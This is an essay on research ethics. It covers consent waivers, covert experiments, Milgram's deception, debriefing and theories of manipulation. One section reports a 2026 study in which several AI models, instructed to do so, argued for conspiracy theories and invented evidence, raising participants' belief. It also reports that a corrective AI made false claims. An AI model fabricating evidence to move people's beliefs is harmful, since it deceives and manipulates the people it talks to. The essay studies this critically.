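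The safeguard account seems the more useful of the two for covert tests, because it separates the shop's true messages from its false ones. It explains less about the Facebook study, in which nobody was forced and every post was real, but many people still felt wronged. The encyclopedia mentions another rationale that may explain their reaction, which is that consent protects people from someone else's arbitrary control. The same rationale explains why subjects may withdraw at any time, which Facebook's users couldn't do. The difficulty with it is that most people would still expect to be asked even if close supervision of the researchers prevented arbitrary control.

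### The five conditions for a waiver

Suppose the psychologist wants to run her comparison on 20,000 customers for a month. She also wants their names and past orders, to see whether regular customers respond differently. She asks the board to waive consent. The board may do so only if it finds and records that her study meets five conditions.

The study must involve no more than minimal risk. In a 2008 letter published by HHS, SACHRP recommended measuring this against the everyday risks of the average person, so that researchers cannot use the dangers people already face to justify exposing them to greater risk. A board should still consider who the subjects are, because the same procedure can be riskier for some people than for others. For example, a message about a delivery easily meets the standard, but a message about unpaid debts might not if it is sent to people in financial trouble.

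The waiver also requires that she could not practicably carry out the research without it. This condition causes the most trouble and is discussed separately below.

If she uses information that identifies people, she must show that the research would not be practicable without the identifying details. Her plan fails this requirement because the shop could replace each name with a random number and send her the order histories under those numbers, which would tell her just as much about regular customers.

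The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. SACHRP advised boards to check whether another law gives people a right to be asked, and whether the subjects in general would object if they knew of the waiver. In one of its examples, a researcher wants 20 years of students' grades with identifying details, which federal law on educational records would normally forbid without written permission. Another example concerns placentas left over from births. These have special significance in some cultures, so using them without asking could wrong people without physically hurting them. More shoppers might object to a university having their order histories than to the wording of a delivery message, which few would mind.

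Finally, she must give the subjects further information afterwards "whenever appropriate". SACHRP noted that a board has to consider this every time but need not always require it. In her case, she could provide the information in a short email with almost no effort.

A board can also let a researcher alter consent instead of waiving it, for example by leaving out the purpose of the study. An alteration must meet the same five conditions as a waiver. Under the text published by HHS, a researcher who is allowed only to alter consent must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know, but a full waiver removes that duty. A researcher who wants to withhold such information may therefore find it simpler to request a full waiver.

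A separate, looser waiver covers studies of public benefits and services that state or local officials run or approve. It requires only that the research be impracticable without the waiver, and the risk need not be minimal. A city testing a new way of paying housing benefit could rely on it, even though losing a payment can hurt a poor family far more than any delivery message could.

### Inconvenient or impossible

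SACHRP's letter, on the HHS website, gives little support to the argument, which the psychologist could make, that 20,000 people are too many to ask. According to the letter, the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver, not just the task of obtaining consent, and convenience, cost and speed should not settle the question by themselves. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* summarises a later SACHRP recommendation that large numbers are no reason for a waiver if the researchers can interact with every subject. The shop's software already shows each customer a message, so it could also show each of them a request for consent.

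Her better argument is that customers who know someone is comparing delivery messages will look at the message, and she wants to know what they do when they aren't thinking about it. SACHRP accepts that research is impracticable if revealing its purpose would make the results meaningless. But it also mentions that there should be a good reason why the study could not use people who can be asked for consent. She could invite customers in January to join occasional tests of how the shop presents its offers, then run hers in April, when few of them would be watching for a test.

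People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of patients' data in which elderly women and severely ill people tended not to reply, which skewed the sample. Such skew is a real problem, but it matters more if she wants to know how all shoppers behave than if she only wants to know whether the wording can make a difference.

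Laurijssen and colleagues reviewed 42 articles and found four uses of "impractical": asking for consent would burden the researchers too much, make the results invalid, harm the subjects, or be meaningless to them. None of the articles that cited the large number of people involved defined how many are too many. The reviewers also argue that the risk of invalid results doesn't make asking impractical. A researcher whose volunteers are unrepresentative could still ask them and run the study, but the study is less valuable. The committee should then consider whether it is still valuable enough.

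SACHRP's reading fits the American wording better, since a study that can't answer its question has hardly been carried out. But the reviewers warn that lenient committees may encourage researchers to design studies in which consent is infeasible. Covert experimenters can do this unintentionally, because consent is impossible by definition when the question is how people behave without knowing that anyone is testing them. Trott, discussing the covert study of an internet forum, rightly replies that the difficulty of running an experiment with consent doesn't show that it is worth running.

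Other countries define impracticability differently. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 sets of guidelines and found that all require both minimal risk and some form of impracticability. Under a British draft from 2014, "a disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources" was enough. Under the Japanese guideline, it is enough that asking would significantly undermine the value of the research, an argument that Laurijssen and colleagues would rule out. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Impracticable to seek consent*, the Australian privacy office looked for "concrete and substantial obstacles, as opposed to mere inconvenience". The psychologist might get her waiver under the British draft but probably not under the Australian test.

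### What can stand in for consent

**Authorised deception.** In *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed telling volunteers in advance that researchers will mislead them, but not about what. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions relies on the same idea. A copy of SACHRP's guidance kept by the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives an example close to the shoe shop. Researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies and then survey them. The customers agree to take part knowing that the study includes deception, but they learn the rest only at the end.

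Asking subjects to agree in advance to being misled is the best of the substitutes, because they decide for themselves whether to trust a researcher who has admitted that she will mislead them. But a general warning may not prepare them for a particular lie. Someone who agrees to be misled about the purpose of a survey has not agreed to be told falsely that they did badly in an intelligence test. The exemption partly deals with this by covering only deception about the nature or purposes of the research. Volunteers may also try to spot the deception, and a covert experimenter has to give up the main secret, which is that there is an experiment.

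A researcher can describe the study to people similar to her subjects and ask whether they would have agreed to take part. Their answers are more reliable than her own guess, and they give a review board evidence for judging whether the subjects would object. Siriwardana and colleagues found one guideline that allows a waiver of consent only if there is no reason to think people would have refused.

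But other people's answers are not the subjects' consent. If 95 percent of a sample of shoppers say yes, then about 1,000 of the psychologist's 20,000 customers would have said no, and she will be experimenting on them anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "presumed consent". It can mean that people have presumably agreed, which is false here, or that they presumably would have agreed if someone had asked. The second may be true, but it's strange to rely on it when the researcher could have asked. It makes more sense for an unconscious patient, who can't be asked.

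**Consulting a community.** A patient whose heart has stopped can't consent to a trial of a new treatment, and there may be no time to find a relative. American rules allow some of these emergency trials to go ahead if, among other conditions, the researchers first consult the communities where they will run them and announce their plans publicly. Emergency researchers also often ask for consent once the patient has recovered enough to give it, according to Laurijssen and colleagues.

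Consultation brings out objections while the plan can still be changed. However, the people who come to a meeting about heart attacks are rarely the ones who later have them, and nobody at the meeting has the authority to give up a neighbour's rights. Consultation is justified in emergencies because the patients are unable to consent, but the subjects of most covert experiments are awake and reading a screen, so researchers could ask them.

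**Opting out.** Some countries treat everyone as an organ donor unless they have refused. A company could likewise include all users in its tests unless they switch testing off. This protects the people who care most and still lets the company keep each test secret. For routine A/B tests, it would be cheap and clearly better than telling users nothing.

Users who don't opt out have not necessarily consented. If a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient doesn't protest, his silence is by convention a kind of agreement, because he can see what is about to happen. But a user who has never opened the settings page has expressed nothing. An opt-out therefore needs a notice that people see, and the shop would have to record and respect their refusals.

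**Terms of service.** Terms like Facebook's Data Use Policy, which its researchers relied on, may establish a contract but little else. Few people read them, they describe possible research too broadly for a reader to tell what he might be part of, and someone whose friends are all on one site may not feel free to leave it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that the moral force of consent involves more than clicking "I agree", and that permission for one use of a person's data can't cover uses he couldn't foresee. They are writing about data used to train AI systems, but a user who accepts a line about improving the service can hardly foresee a study of his moods either.

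### Hidden facts that would have changed the decision

Volunteers in any study are unaware of many facts about it, so we need a way to tell which of these gaps invalidate their consent. An attractive answer is that hiding a fact matters only if the person would have refused had she known it. The volunteers in Trott's word study would presumably still have joined if they had known which words mattered. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) includes a similar rule that the information withheld must be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part.

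The philosopher Tom Dougherty gave the best-known defence of part of this idea in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argued that someone who lies about a "deal breaker", a fact that would have made the other person unwilling, has sex without that person's valid consent. He held that this is seriously wrong even if the fact looks trivial to everybody else, because consent depends on what the deceived person was willing to do. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who would never help a tobacco company has not validly consented to a study if the researchers lied to her about being funded by one.

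That makes the UNC Charlotte rule look too weak, because it depends on what is likely to sway people in general, and a fact that wouldn't matter to most volunteers may decide whether one of them takes part. Researchers can't discover everything that would make each person refuse. It seems fair to expect a volunteer with an unusual objection to ask about it, but if she does, the researchers have to answer her truthfully.

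Dougherty's argument also supports only half of the attractive answer. It shows that hiding a deal breaker undermines consent, but not that hiding anything else is harmless. If a researcher lies about a serious side effect to a volunteer so devoted to science that she would have joined anyway, her devotion doesn't excuse the lie, because she had a claim to decide with the facts in front of her. The test also relies on the researcher to predict whether people would still take part if they knew the truth, and the researcher has the most to gain from predicting that they would.

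The test cannot be applied to a fully covert experiment, because it separates the facts that invalidate an agreement from those that don't, and the shop's customers never made an agreement. If the psychologist says that knowing about her study would not have changed their minds, she is again making a claim about what they would have agreed to.

### Whether some research needs no consent

A more radical defence of covert experiments is that researchers sometimes don't need consent at all. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *(Why) Should We Require Consent to Participation in Research?* (2014) that no simple principle, such as autonomy or bodily integrity, can justify a general requirement of consent. The state makes people pay taxes and sit on juries for the common good, and medical knowledge is a common good too, so he thought a state could in principle sometimes be justified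 in making people take part in research. He still favoured a general rule against compulsion, for practical reasons.

He also questioned the usual appeal to Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Wertheimer, Kant connected respect for people with whether they could rationally consent to how they are treated, not with whether they actually had. A harmless comparison of two true messages would pass that test.

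In work reviewed by Laurijssen and colleagues, the bioethicists Ballantyne and Schaefer argue that people have a moral duty to contribute to research, and that this can justify using public health records without consent even when asking would be feasible. Siriwardana and colleagues recount that Chalmers and colleagues complained of a double standard in 1987. A doctor who is unsure which of two standard treatments is better may choose one on a hunch, but must meet much stricter consent requirements to choose at random and record what happens. Only the second approach shows which treatment works better.

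The complaint about a double standard is strong when the person might have received either option anyway and would have had no say in the choice. The two delivery messages meet this condition, but OkCupid's false match scores do not, because no user would normally have received them. It is doubtful that Facebook's experiment does, because it changed people's feeds far more than users had reason to expect. The complaint also fails where people would normally have a choice. A patient can ask her doctor why he prefers one drug, and if a computer picked it, she may want to know that.

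The comparison with taxes and juries is limited because legislatures impose those duties openly, on everyone who meets the same description, and people can contest them in court or vote to change them. Jurors, for example, have to serve, but they are told that they have been called. A psychologist or a company that privately decides to enrol strangers has no such authority. Even if people do owe something to research, it doesn't follow that any particular researcher may enforce that obligation, or may do so in secret.

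## Deceiving participants and telling them afterwards

So far the psychologist in the shoe shop has only wanted to stay silent. Suppose she now wants to tell half the customers that only two pairs are left, even though the warehouse is full. She would need to justify giving them a false belief and plan how to correct it. Psychologists have argued about both since the early 1960s, largely because of Stanley Milgram's experiments.

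### Milgram's obedience study

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) described recruiting 40 men around New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who pretended to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be teacher and who learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role. A man playing the experimenter then had the accountant strapped into a chair in the next room.

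The volunteer tested the learner on pairs of words. For each mistake, the volunteer had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner never received a shock, but each volunteer got a real one of 45 volts beforehand to convince him that the machine worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. Whenever a volunteer balked, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

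Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up expected about one person in a hundred to reach 450 volts. Twenty-six of the 40 men did, and none stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the staff stopped the session.

The men had agreed to a study of memory, and Milgram lied to them about its purpose, the draw for roles, the other volunteer and the shocks.

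### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

The following year, the psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked the study in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (Baumrind, 1964), arguing that a subject has a right to expect the psychologist to have some concern for his welfare. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she used Milgram's own detached descriptions of his subjects' distress as evidence that he had shown too little concern. She accepted that medical researchers may sometimes have to harm people to get their results, but thought social psychology was unlikely to save lives. She also saw few parallels between the laboratory and the Nazi death camps, which Milgram hoped to help explain.

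Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, quotes Diana Baumrind's condition for any study like Milgram's. The researcher would have to inform subjects fully of "the dangers of serious aftereffects" and show that his remedies restored their well-being. A researcher could meet the first part without revealing the deception, by warning volunteers that they might find the experience extremely stressful. Some volunteers would then decline to take part, and the warning is meant for them.

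Milgram's main defense was that his subjects had experienced "momentary excitement" and not harm. He also wrote that he had not expected the extreme tension. In a questionnaire he sent them, 83.7 percent expressed positive feelings about having taken part and 1.3 percent negative ones. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* adds that obedient and defiant subjects gave similar answers. A psychiatrist looked at 40 people who seemed most likely to have suffered and reported no lasting harm.

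The survey is evidence against the prediction that many people would be damaged. However, Macquarie University's *Psychologists say Milgram's famous experiment on obedience to authority has been misunderstood* reports that 659 of 800 people gave feedback, and the most upset may be among those who did not. Alex Haslam, one of the researchers who read that feedback in the archive, thinks people were content mainly because they did not believe they had done anything wrong, which he credits largely to Milgram's persuasiveness.

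A 1970 experiment described by Gibson supports Haslam's reading. Kenneth Ring and two colleagues put people through a similar procedure and varied what they told them afterwards. Participants who got a full debriefing that expressed approval of their behaviour were generally positive about taking part, while those who got no debriefing were more negative. Participants' satisfaction may therefore only show that they were reassured well afterwards.

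Gibson also recounts an argument by the philosopher Steven Patten. Milgram thought the stress he caused was acceptable because of what science would gain. His subjects could defend the shocks in the same way, since they also believed they were helping science. If they behaved immorally, as Milgram claimed, then so did he. The comparison isn't exact, because Milgram knew that the learner was safe and his subjects did not. But it shows that he couldn't excuse himself by appealing to the experiment's value and still condemn them for trusting in it.

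### What Milgram told his subjects afterwards

The paragraph headed "Interview and dehoax" in Milgram's article mentions a friendly reconciliation with the learner and efforts to reduce tension. Readers took this to mean that every participant learned immediately that the shocks were fake. The Open University's *The case for the defence* still tells students that Milgram revealed the true purpose immediately after the study.

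Milgram did not tell most of his subjects the truth after the experiment. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, reviews what researchers found after Milgram's papers became available in the 1990s. One of them, Gina Perry, established that about 600 people left the laboratory believing that they had given someone real shocks. Milgram had apparently told most of them a milder false story, that the machine was designed for mice and small rats, so its alarming labels did not apply to a man. He gave a full and honest account only to people in his last few versions of the experiment.

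He did this because he feared that word would get around New Haven, and he could learn nothing from volunteers who had heard that the shocks were fake. But some participants did not believe the reassurance, and one man checked the obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner.

The archive also undermines Milgram's claim that the tension surprised him. It may have surprised him when his students ran a first trial in 1960, but he predicted "extreme tension" in his research proposal of January 1961, before the official experiments began. Subjects warned him that nobody had screened them for medical problems, but he never introduced screening. One later wrote to him about having had a mild heart attack since the experiment, though nobody can say whether the experiment caused it.

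Some of Milgram's subjects may have suffered less than their behaviour suggests, because they doubted what they saw. The Psychologist reports an analysis of 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions, in which most participants were sceptical that anyone had come to serious harm. Their obedience means less if they saw through the deception, though Milgram put them through an ordeal if they believed it. Russell replies that uncertainty is enough for the experiment to work, because someone who suspects a trick and carries on is still risking another person's life. If that is right, Milgram's elaborate lies were less necessary than he thought.

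### The psychologists' checklist

The dispute helped bring about stricter ethics codes for American psychologists. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's current code covers deception and can be summarized as five questions.

1. Does the study's likely scientific, educational or practical value justify the deception?
2. Is it unfeasible to get the results by an effective method that doesn't deceive anyone?
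3. Can the researcher reasonably expect that the study will cause no physical pain or severe emotional distress? If not, she may not deceive people about it, however valuable it is.
4. Will she explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes, and at the latest when she has collected all her data?
5. Will she let people withdraw their data once they know?

Milgram's study would fail on the third question, since he expected extreme tension. On the fourth, the code would let a researcher who shared his worry about gossip wait until the last session to reveal the trick, but it doesn't permit a second lie in the meantime.

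The false message about the last two pairs of shoes is unlikely to cause severe distress, but it may not pass the second question. The psychologist could wait until some models really are down to two pairs, then mention this to a random half of the people looking at them. This would take longer and teach her only about shoes that are nearly sold out, but it is still a feasible way to find out whether scarcity increases sales. The code also treats permission to deceive separately from permission to proceed without consent, so passing all five questions would not entitle her to experiment on customers who had not consented.

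An honest alternative is not always better. An undated note by Milgram, which Russell quotes, describes a version of his study with real shocks. Well-paid volunteers would take the learner's place, knowing they might receive up to 450 volts. This would have removed one lie, but it would have meant electrocuting somebody.

### The economists' ban

Experimental economists follow a simpler rule: they do not deceive participants at all. Their journals generally refuse experiments that break it. The reason is mostly practical. Economists pay people according to the choices they make in games, and the results are unreliable if players suspect that the rules on the screen are false or that their partner is a computer. Researchers at a university also draw on the same students, so one who deceives them benefits from the publication, while colleagues have to work with students who are now suspicious.

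Milgram also feared gossip, but he drew the opposite conclusion and lied to subjects who had finished, to keep future subjects trusting. The economists ban deception for the same purpose, though most of them count only false statements as deception. John Hey, an experimental economist, insisted in 1998 on the difference between not telling subjects something and telling them something wrong. The ban was never meant to settle questions about consent. It would therefore allow the comparison of two true delivery messages, although nobody asked the customers, but not the false claim about the last two pairs.

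In *To deceive or not to deceive* (2008), Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter tested whether deceiving people makes them worse subjects for later research. They deceived some of the participants in one study, told them so, and invited them to another. The deception affected which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played in the second study. The researchers saw this as qualified support for the ban.

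Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson came to a different view in *Much Ado About Deception* (2012). They studied people who had been deceived themselves in one experiment, and people with only indirect exposure to deception in another. They did not find in either experiment that deception made later results invalid.

The two findings are compatible, because deception could discourage some people from returning but barely change the behaviour of those who do. Neither supports a confident claim that one lie makes a pool of subjects unusable, or that lying does no harm. Both findings also concern volunteers who can decide whether to come back. Customers in a covert test become suspicious only if someone tells them about it, so a company has a selfish reason to keep quiet, which a laboratory with a duty to debrief doesn't have.

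### How to debrief someone

Suppose customers give the psychologist permission in advance to mislead them with her false message. She should start the debriefing by telling them that they were in a study of scarcity, that the shop had plenty of shoes, and why she thought she had to say otherwise. If she assigned the messages at random, she should say so, because customers may otherwise think the shop singled them out as gullible.

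The researcher then has to correct the participants' false beliefs, which takes more than admitting the deception. A customer who bought shoes in a hurry may still think that they are popular and sell out fast. She may also have bought shoes she wouldn't otherwise have wanted, so the shop should offer to take them back.

The psychologist then offers to let participants withdraw their data. This gives them some control over an experiment they entered without the full facts, although it can't undo their having been in it. She has to make the offer while she can still tell whose data is whose, which she can't do once she has replaced the names with random numbers and destroyed the list linking them. People who were angry about the message may be the most likely to withdraw, which could skew her results, so she should report how many people withdrew.

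Finally, she tells them whom to contact with questions and complaints, preferably including someone outside her team. Milgram's subjects took their worries about medical screening to Milgram, who ignored them.

### Beliefs that survive the correction

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975) that a false belief can outlast the evidence for it. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Afterwards they explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Observers who watched the whole session, including the debriefing, misjudged the participants' ability in the same way.

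This probably happens because people look for reasons why a result might be true. Someone with a high score may recall that friends confide in her and conclude that she is a good judge of feelings. After the researcher tells her the score was false, her friends still confide in her, so her conclusion seems to have independent support.

Ross and his colleagues then tried what they called process debriefing, in which they also explained how such impressions persist. This generally removed people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. The explanation takes little extra effort, so a researcher who has told people something false about their own abilities has little excuse for leaving it out.

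Corrections of ordinary facts have a similar weakness. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read that paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard had caused a warehouse fire, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause. A debriefing should therefore give people a true account to replace the false one.

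### The 2026 conspiracy study

Some researchers have to expose people to the harm they want to understand. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare this with medical challenge trials, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. They complain that social scientists do the equivalent with less control and vaguer rules.

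Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of the 3,996 people in the analysis then had a written conversation with an AI system, which the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, they also permitted it to invent evidence.

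| Model | Change after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The changes are in points on the 100-point scale. A typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. The fourth study also covered social media posts, but for ethical reasons the researchers had people write imaginary posts rather than spread a conspiracy theory in public.

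A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted the research from review. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might not be accurate. This warning is much vaguer than the one participants receive in authorised deception. A participant can read it as the usual disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes, and not suspect that researchers have told this one to lie.

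The debriefing was much better than the warning. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy were told that the AI might have used fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aeroplanes rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

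In the first study, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second, it lowered belief by an average of 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. On average, then, participants left slightly more sceptical of the theory than they had arrived, which is about as much as a debriefing could be expected to achieve on the day.

But Costello and colleagues measured this immediately, when people had just confirmed in writing that they had probably heard falsehoods, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. There is some reason to expect the correction to last, because it is itself a conversation arguing against a conspiracy theory, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the effect of such conversations lasted at least two months. However, participants in that study had not first heard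 a fluent case for the conspiracy theory, and belief perseverance is a problem for people who have.

A correction that works on average can also fail to reach some people. Anyone who closed the browser after the first conversation presumably never saw it. That conversation also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The researchers measured general conspiracy belief before and after the first conversation but not after the correction, so they can't tell from this measure whether the correction reversed that increase too.

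An AI arguing against a conspiracy could also invent evidence, and in the first study about 12 percent of its supporting claims were false. The people who heard these claims got no corrective conversation in the first three studies. They had moved towards the truth, which may be why a correction seemed unnecessary, but some left with false reasons for a sound conclusion. Under Standard 8.08 of the Association's code, researchers should correct any misconceptions they know of, and the code makes no exception for helpful falsehoods.

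### When debriefing is impossible or harmful

Sometimes a researcher can't debrief her subjects because she has no way to contact them. Upworthy's readers could see headlines without an account, and someone who passes an actor in the street leaves no contact details. Sen and colleagues note that guidelines for internet research recognise the limits of debriefing in large or anonymous studies.

A large number of participants is not, on its own, a good excuse for failing to tell them about the deception afterwards. Facebook could have shown a notice to everyone in its experiment, since it had already changed what each of them saw, and OkCupid did send its users their correct match scores. A researcher usually knows before she starts whether she will be able to reach people again. If she won't, she can still compare two true messages, but she should not lie to participants, because she could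 not correct the lie afterwards.

In other cases, learning the truth is itself painful. Milgram argued that his subjects had learned something valuable about themselves. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman asked what right an experimenter has to give people disturbing insights they had not asked for. One of Milgram's subjects, a social worker, went to 450 volts. His wife told him, "You can call yourself an Eichmann," and he said a year later that he had learned something of personal importance.

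Milgram faced the problem most sharply in a version of the experiment that he never published. Twenty people each brought a friend or relative, who secretly agreed to play the learner. Only 15 percent of the twenty went to the last switch. When one man did, Milgram suggested they tell the man's friend that the man had known all along the shocks were fake. The lie might have saved the friendship, and it also spared Milgram from having to answer for putting it at risk.

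Standard 8.08 lets psychologists delay or withhold information if humane values justify it, provided they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. The exception is necessary, but the psychologist who decides whether the truth would be too painful would often be embarrassed by it. It would be safer for a review board to decide before the study begins.

The sociologist Laud Humphreys left himself no good way to debrief the men he studied. In the 1960s he watched men having sex in public toilets while pretending to be a lookout, and noted their car number plates. About a year later he changed his appearance and visited 50 of them at home under the cover of a health survey. Many were married, and sex between men was a crime in nearly every American state. A letter explaining the real reason for the visit could have broken up a man's family or sent him to prison, so keeping silent was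 probably the kindest option left. But the letter would have been dangerous only because Humphreys had secretly identified the men, and he could have foreseen that danger before he began recording number plates.

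## Telling an experiment from manipulation

Standard 8.07 permits a psychologist to deceive her volunteers if she can answer yes to every question in it, but she may still be manipulating them. A company may also be manipulating its customers even if it never lies to them. Critics of covert experiments sometimes call any test that people don't know about "manipulation", but using the word that broadly doesn't distinguish a harmless comparison of two messages from an invented shortage. It helps to split the charge of manipulation into two questions.

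### The treatment and the concealment

A covert experiment can manipulate people through its treatment or its concealment. The treatment is manipulative if showing people the message, or putting them in the situation, would be manipulation even if nobody were recording the results. The concealment is manipulative when it keeps people in a situation they would leave if they knew about the test.

A test can be covert without a manipulative treatment, and a treatment can manipulate people who agreed to take part.

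| | People don't know about the test | People agreed to take part |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment doesn't manipulate | A shop shows half its customers a green "Buy" button and the other half an orange one | Volunteers press a key when they recognise a word |
| The treatment manipulates | A shop falsely tells half its customers that only two pairs are left | Volunteers talk to an AI that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory |

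The 2026 conspiracy study had willing participants and a careful debriefing. But if an acquaintance spent ten minutes at dinner giving someone made-up evidence for a conspiracy theory, most people would call it manipulation. The participants' consent may make the conversation acceptable, but arguing from fabricated evidence is still dishonest.

Whether concealing an experiment is manipulative depends on the purpose of the secrecy. In the word study, secrecy keeps people's responses normal without steering them. Most customers who found out about the button test wouldn't mind and would still buy their shoes. But suppose a social media site hides cheerful posts for a week to see whether readers become gloomier. One reader has been depressed and would have closed the app if she had known. The secrecy kept her reading, regardless of how the missing posts affected her mood.

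An experimenter can manipulate people without setting out to trap them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. By that standard, an experimenter who says nothing because they suspect people would leave if told is manipulating them, but one with good grounds for thinking that nobody would mind is not.

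Unlike the test for deal breakers, which requires that people have agreed to something, the question about concealment also applies to a fully covert experiment. The reader is scrolling through her feed, and she would stop if she knew about the experiment.

The question about the treatment is harder, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Influence that people can't see

In 2019 the technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and, in words quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "couldn't easily become aware of". The second condition matters for experiments. Hardly anyone notices that an orange button has caught her eye, but a customer who wondered about it could quickly work out that shops choose colours to attract attention.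 A Facebook user in 2012, by contrast, could have discovered that posts were missing from her feed only by visiting her friends' pages one by one.

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, explains the appeal of defining manipulation as hidden influence. If someone notices an influence and willingly goes along with it, it's hard to say what is wrong, and if they notice it but can't help going along, it looks like coercion. Secrecy therefore seems to distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion.

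Klenk nevertheless thinks the definition is false, and one of his counterexamples comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. He has manipulated her, but she knew all along what he was doing.

A defender of the definition can reply that Janice could have gone anyway, and that she knowingly gave in to a bad reason, so her father pressured her but didn't manipulate her. The word can be used this way, though it then excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which many people would give as typical examples of manipulation.

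Klenk has another objection that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about Janice. Suppose a car salesman plays on buyers' pride by asking what their colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation must stay hidden, he manipulates the buyer who doesn't notice the trick but not the buyer who does, although he says the same thing to both. Klenk adds that this view encourages people to blame victims for failing to notice, and to educate the public when they should restrain manipulators.

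The obvious fix is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk reports that some defenders of the hidden-influence definition reject this change, but anyone judging an experiment needs it. A review board has to decide before the experiment begins, when nobody can know which subjects will notice the influence.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings, as if they were levers. In his account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should fit what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

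Noggle's account explains how people can manipulate with true statements. In one of his examples, Jill worries that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of her job so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. A shop could do something similar by showing a true message about rising prices only to customers who had just been reading about debt.

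The account explains pressure less well. Suppose a researcher phones a reluctant man every evening until he agrees to join her study. She has told him nothing false, and his irritation is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as tactics that look like manipulation but involve no trickery.

Noggle replies, in a 2025 version of his theory, that such pressure makes people act against their better judgment, and that doing so is also a mistake. This reply works for a man who knows he should refuse and gives in out of weakness. But another man might calmly decide that quiet evenings are worth an hour in a laboratory. He has made no mistake, even though the researcher treated both men the same way.

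The ideal is also hard to determine. Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. It isn't obvious how cheerful someone ought to feel about her friends' week, so it's hard to tell when a site that hides some of their good news has made her too gloomy.

### Influence that doesn't engage reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) called an action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests asking whether the influence respects that capacity, but accepts that no single definition covers every case.

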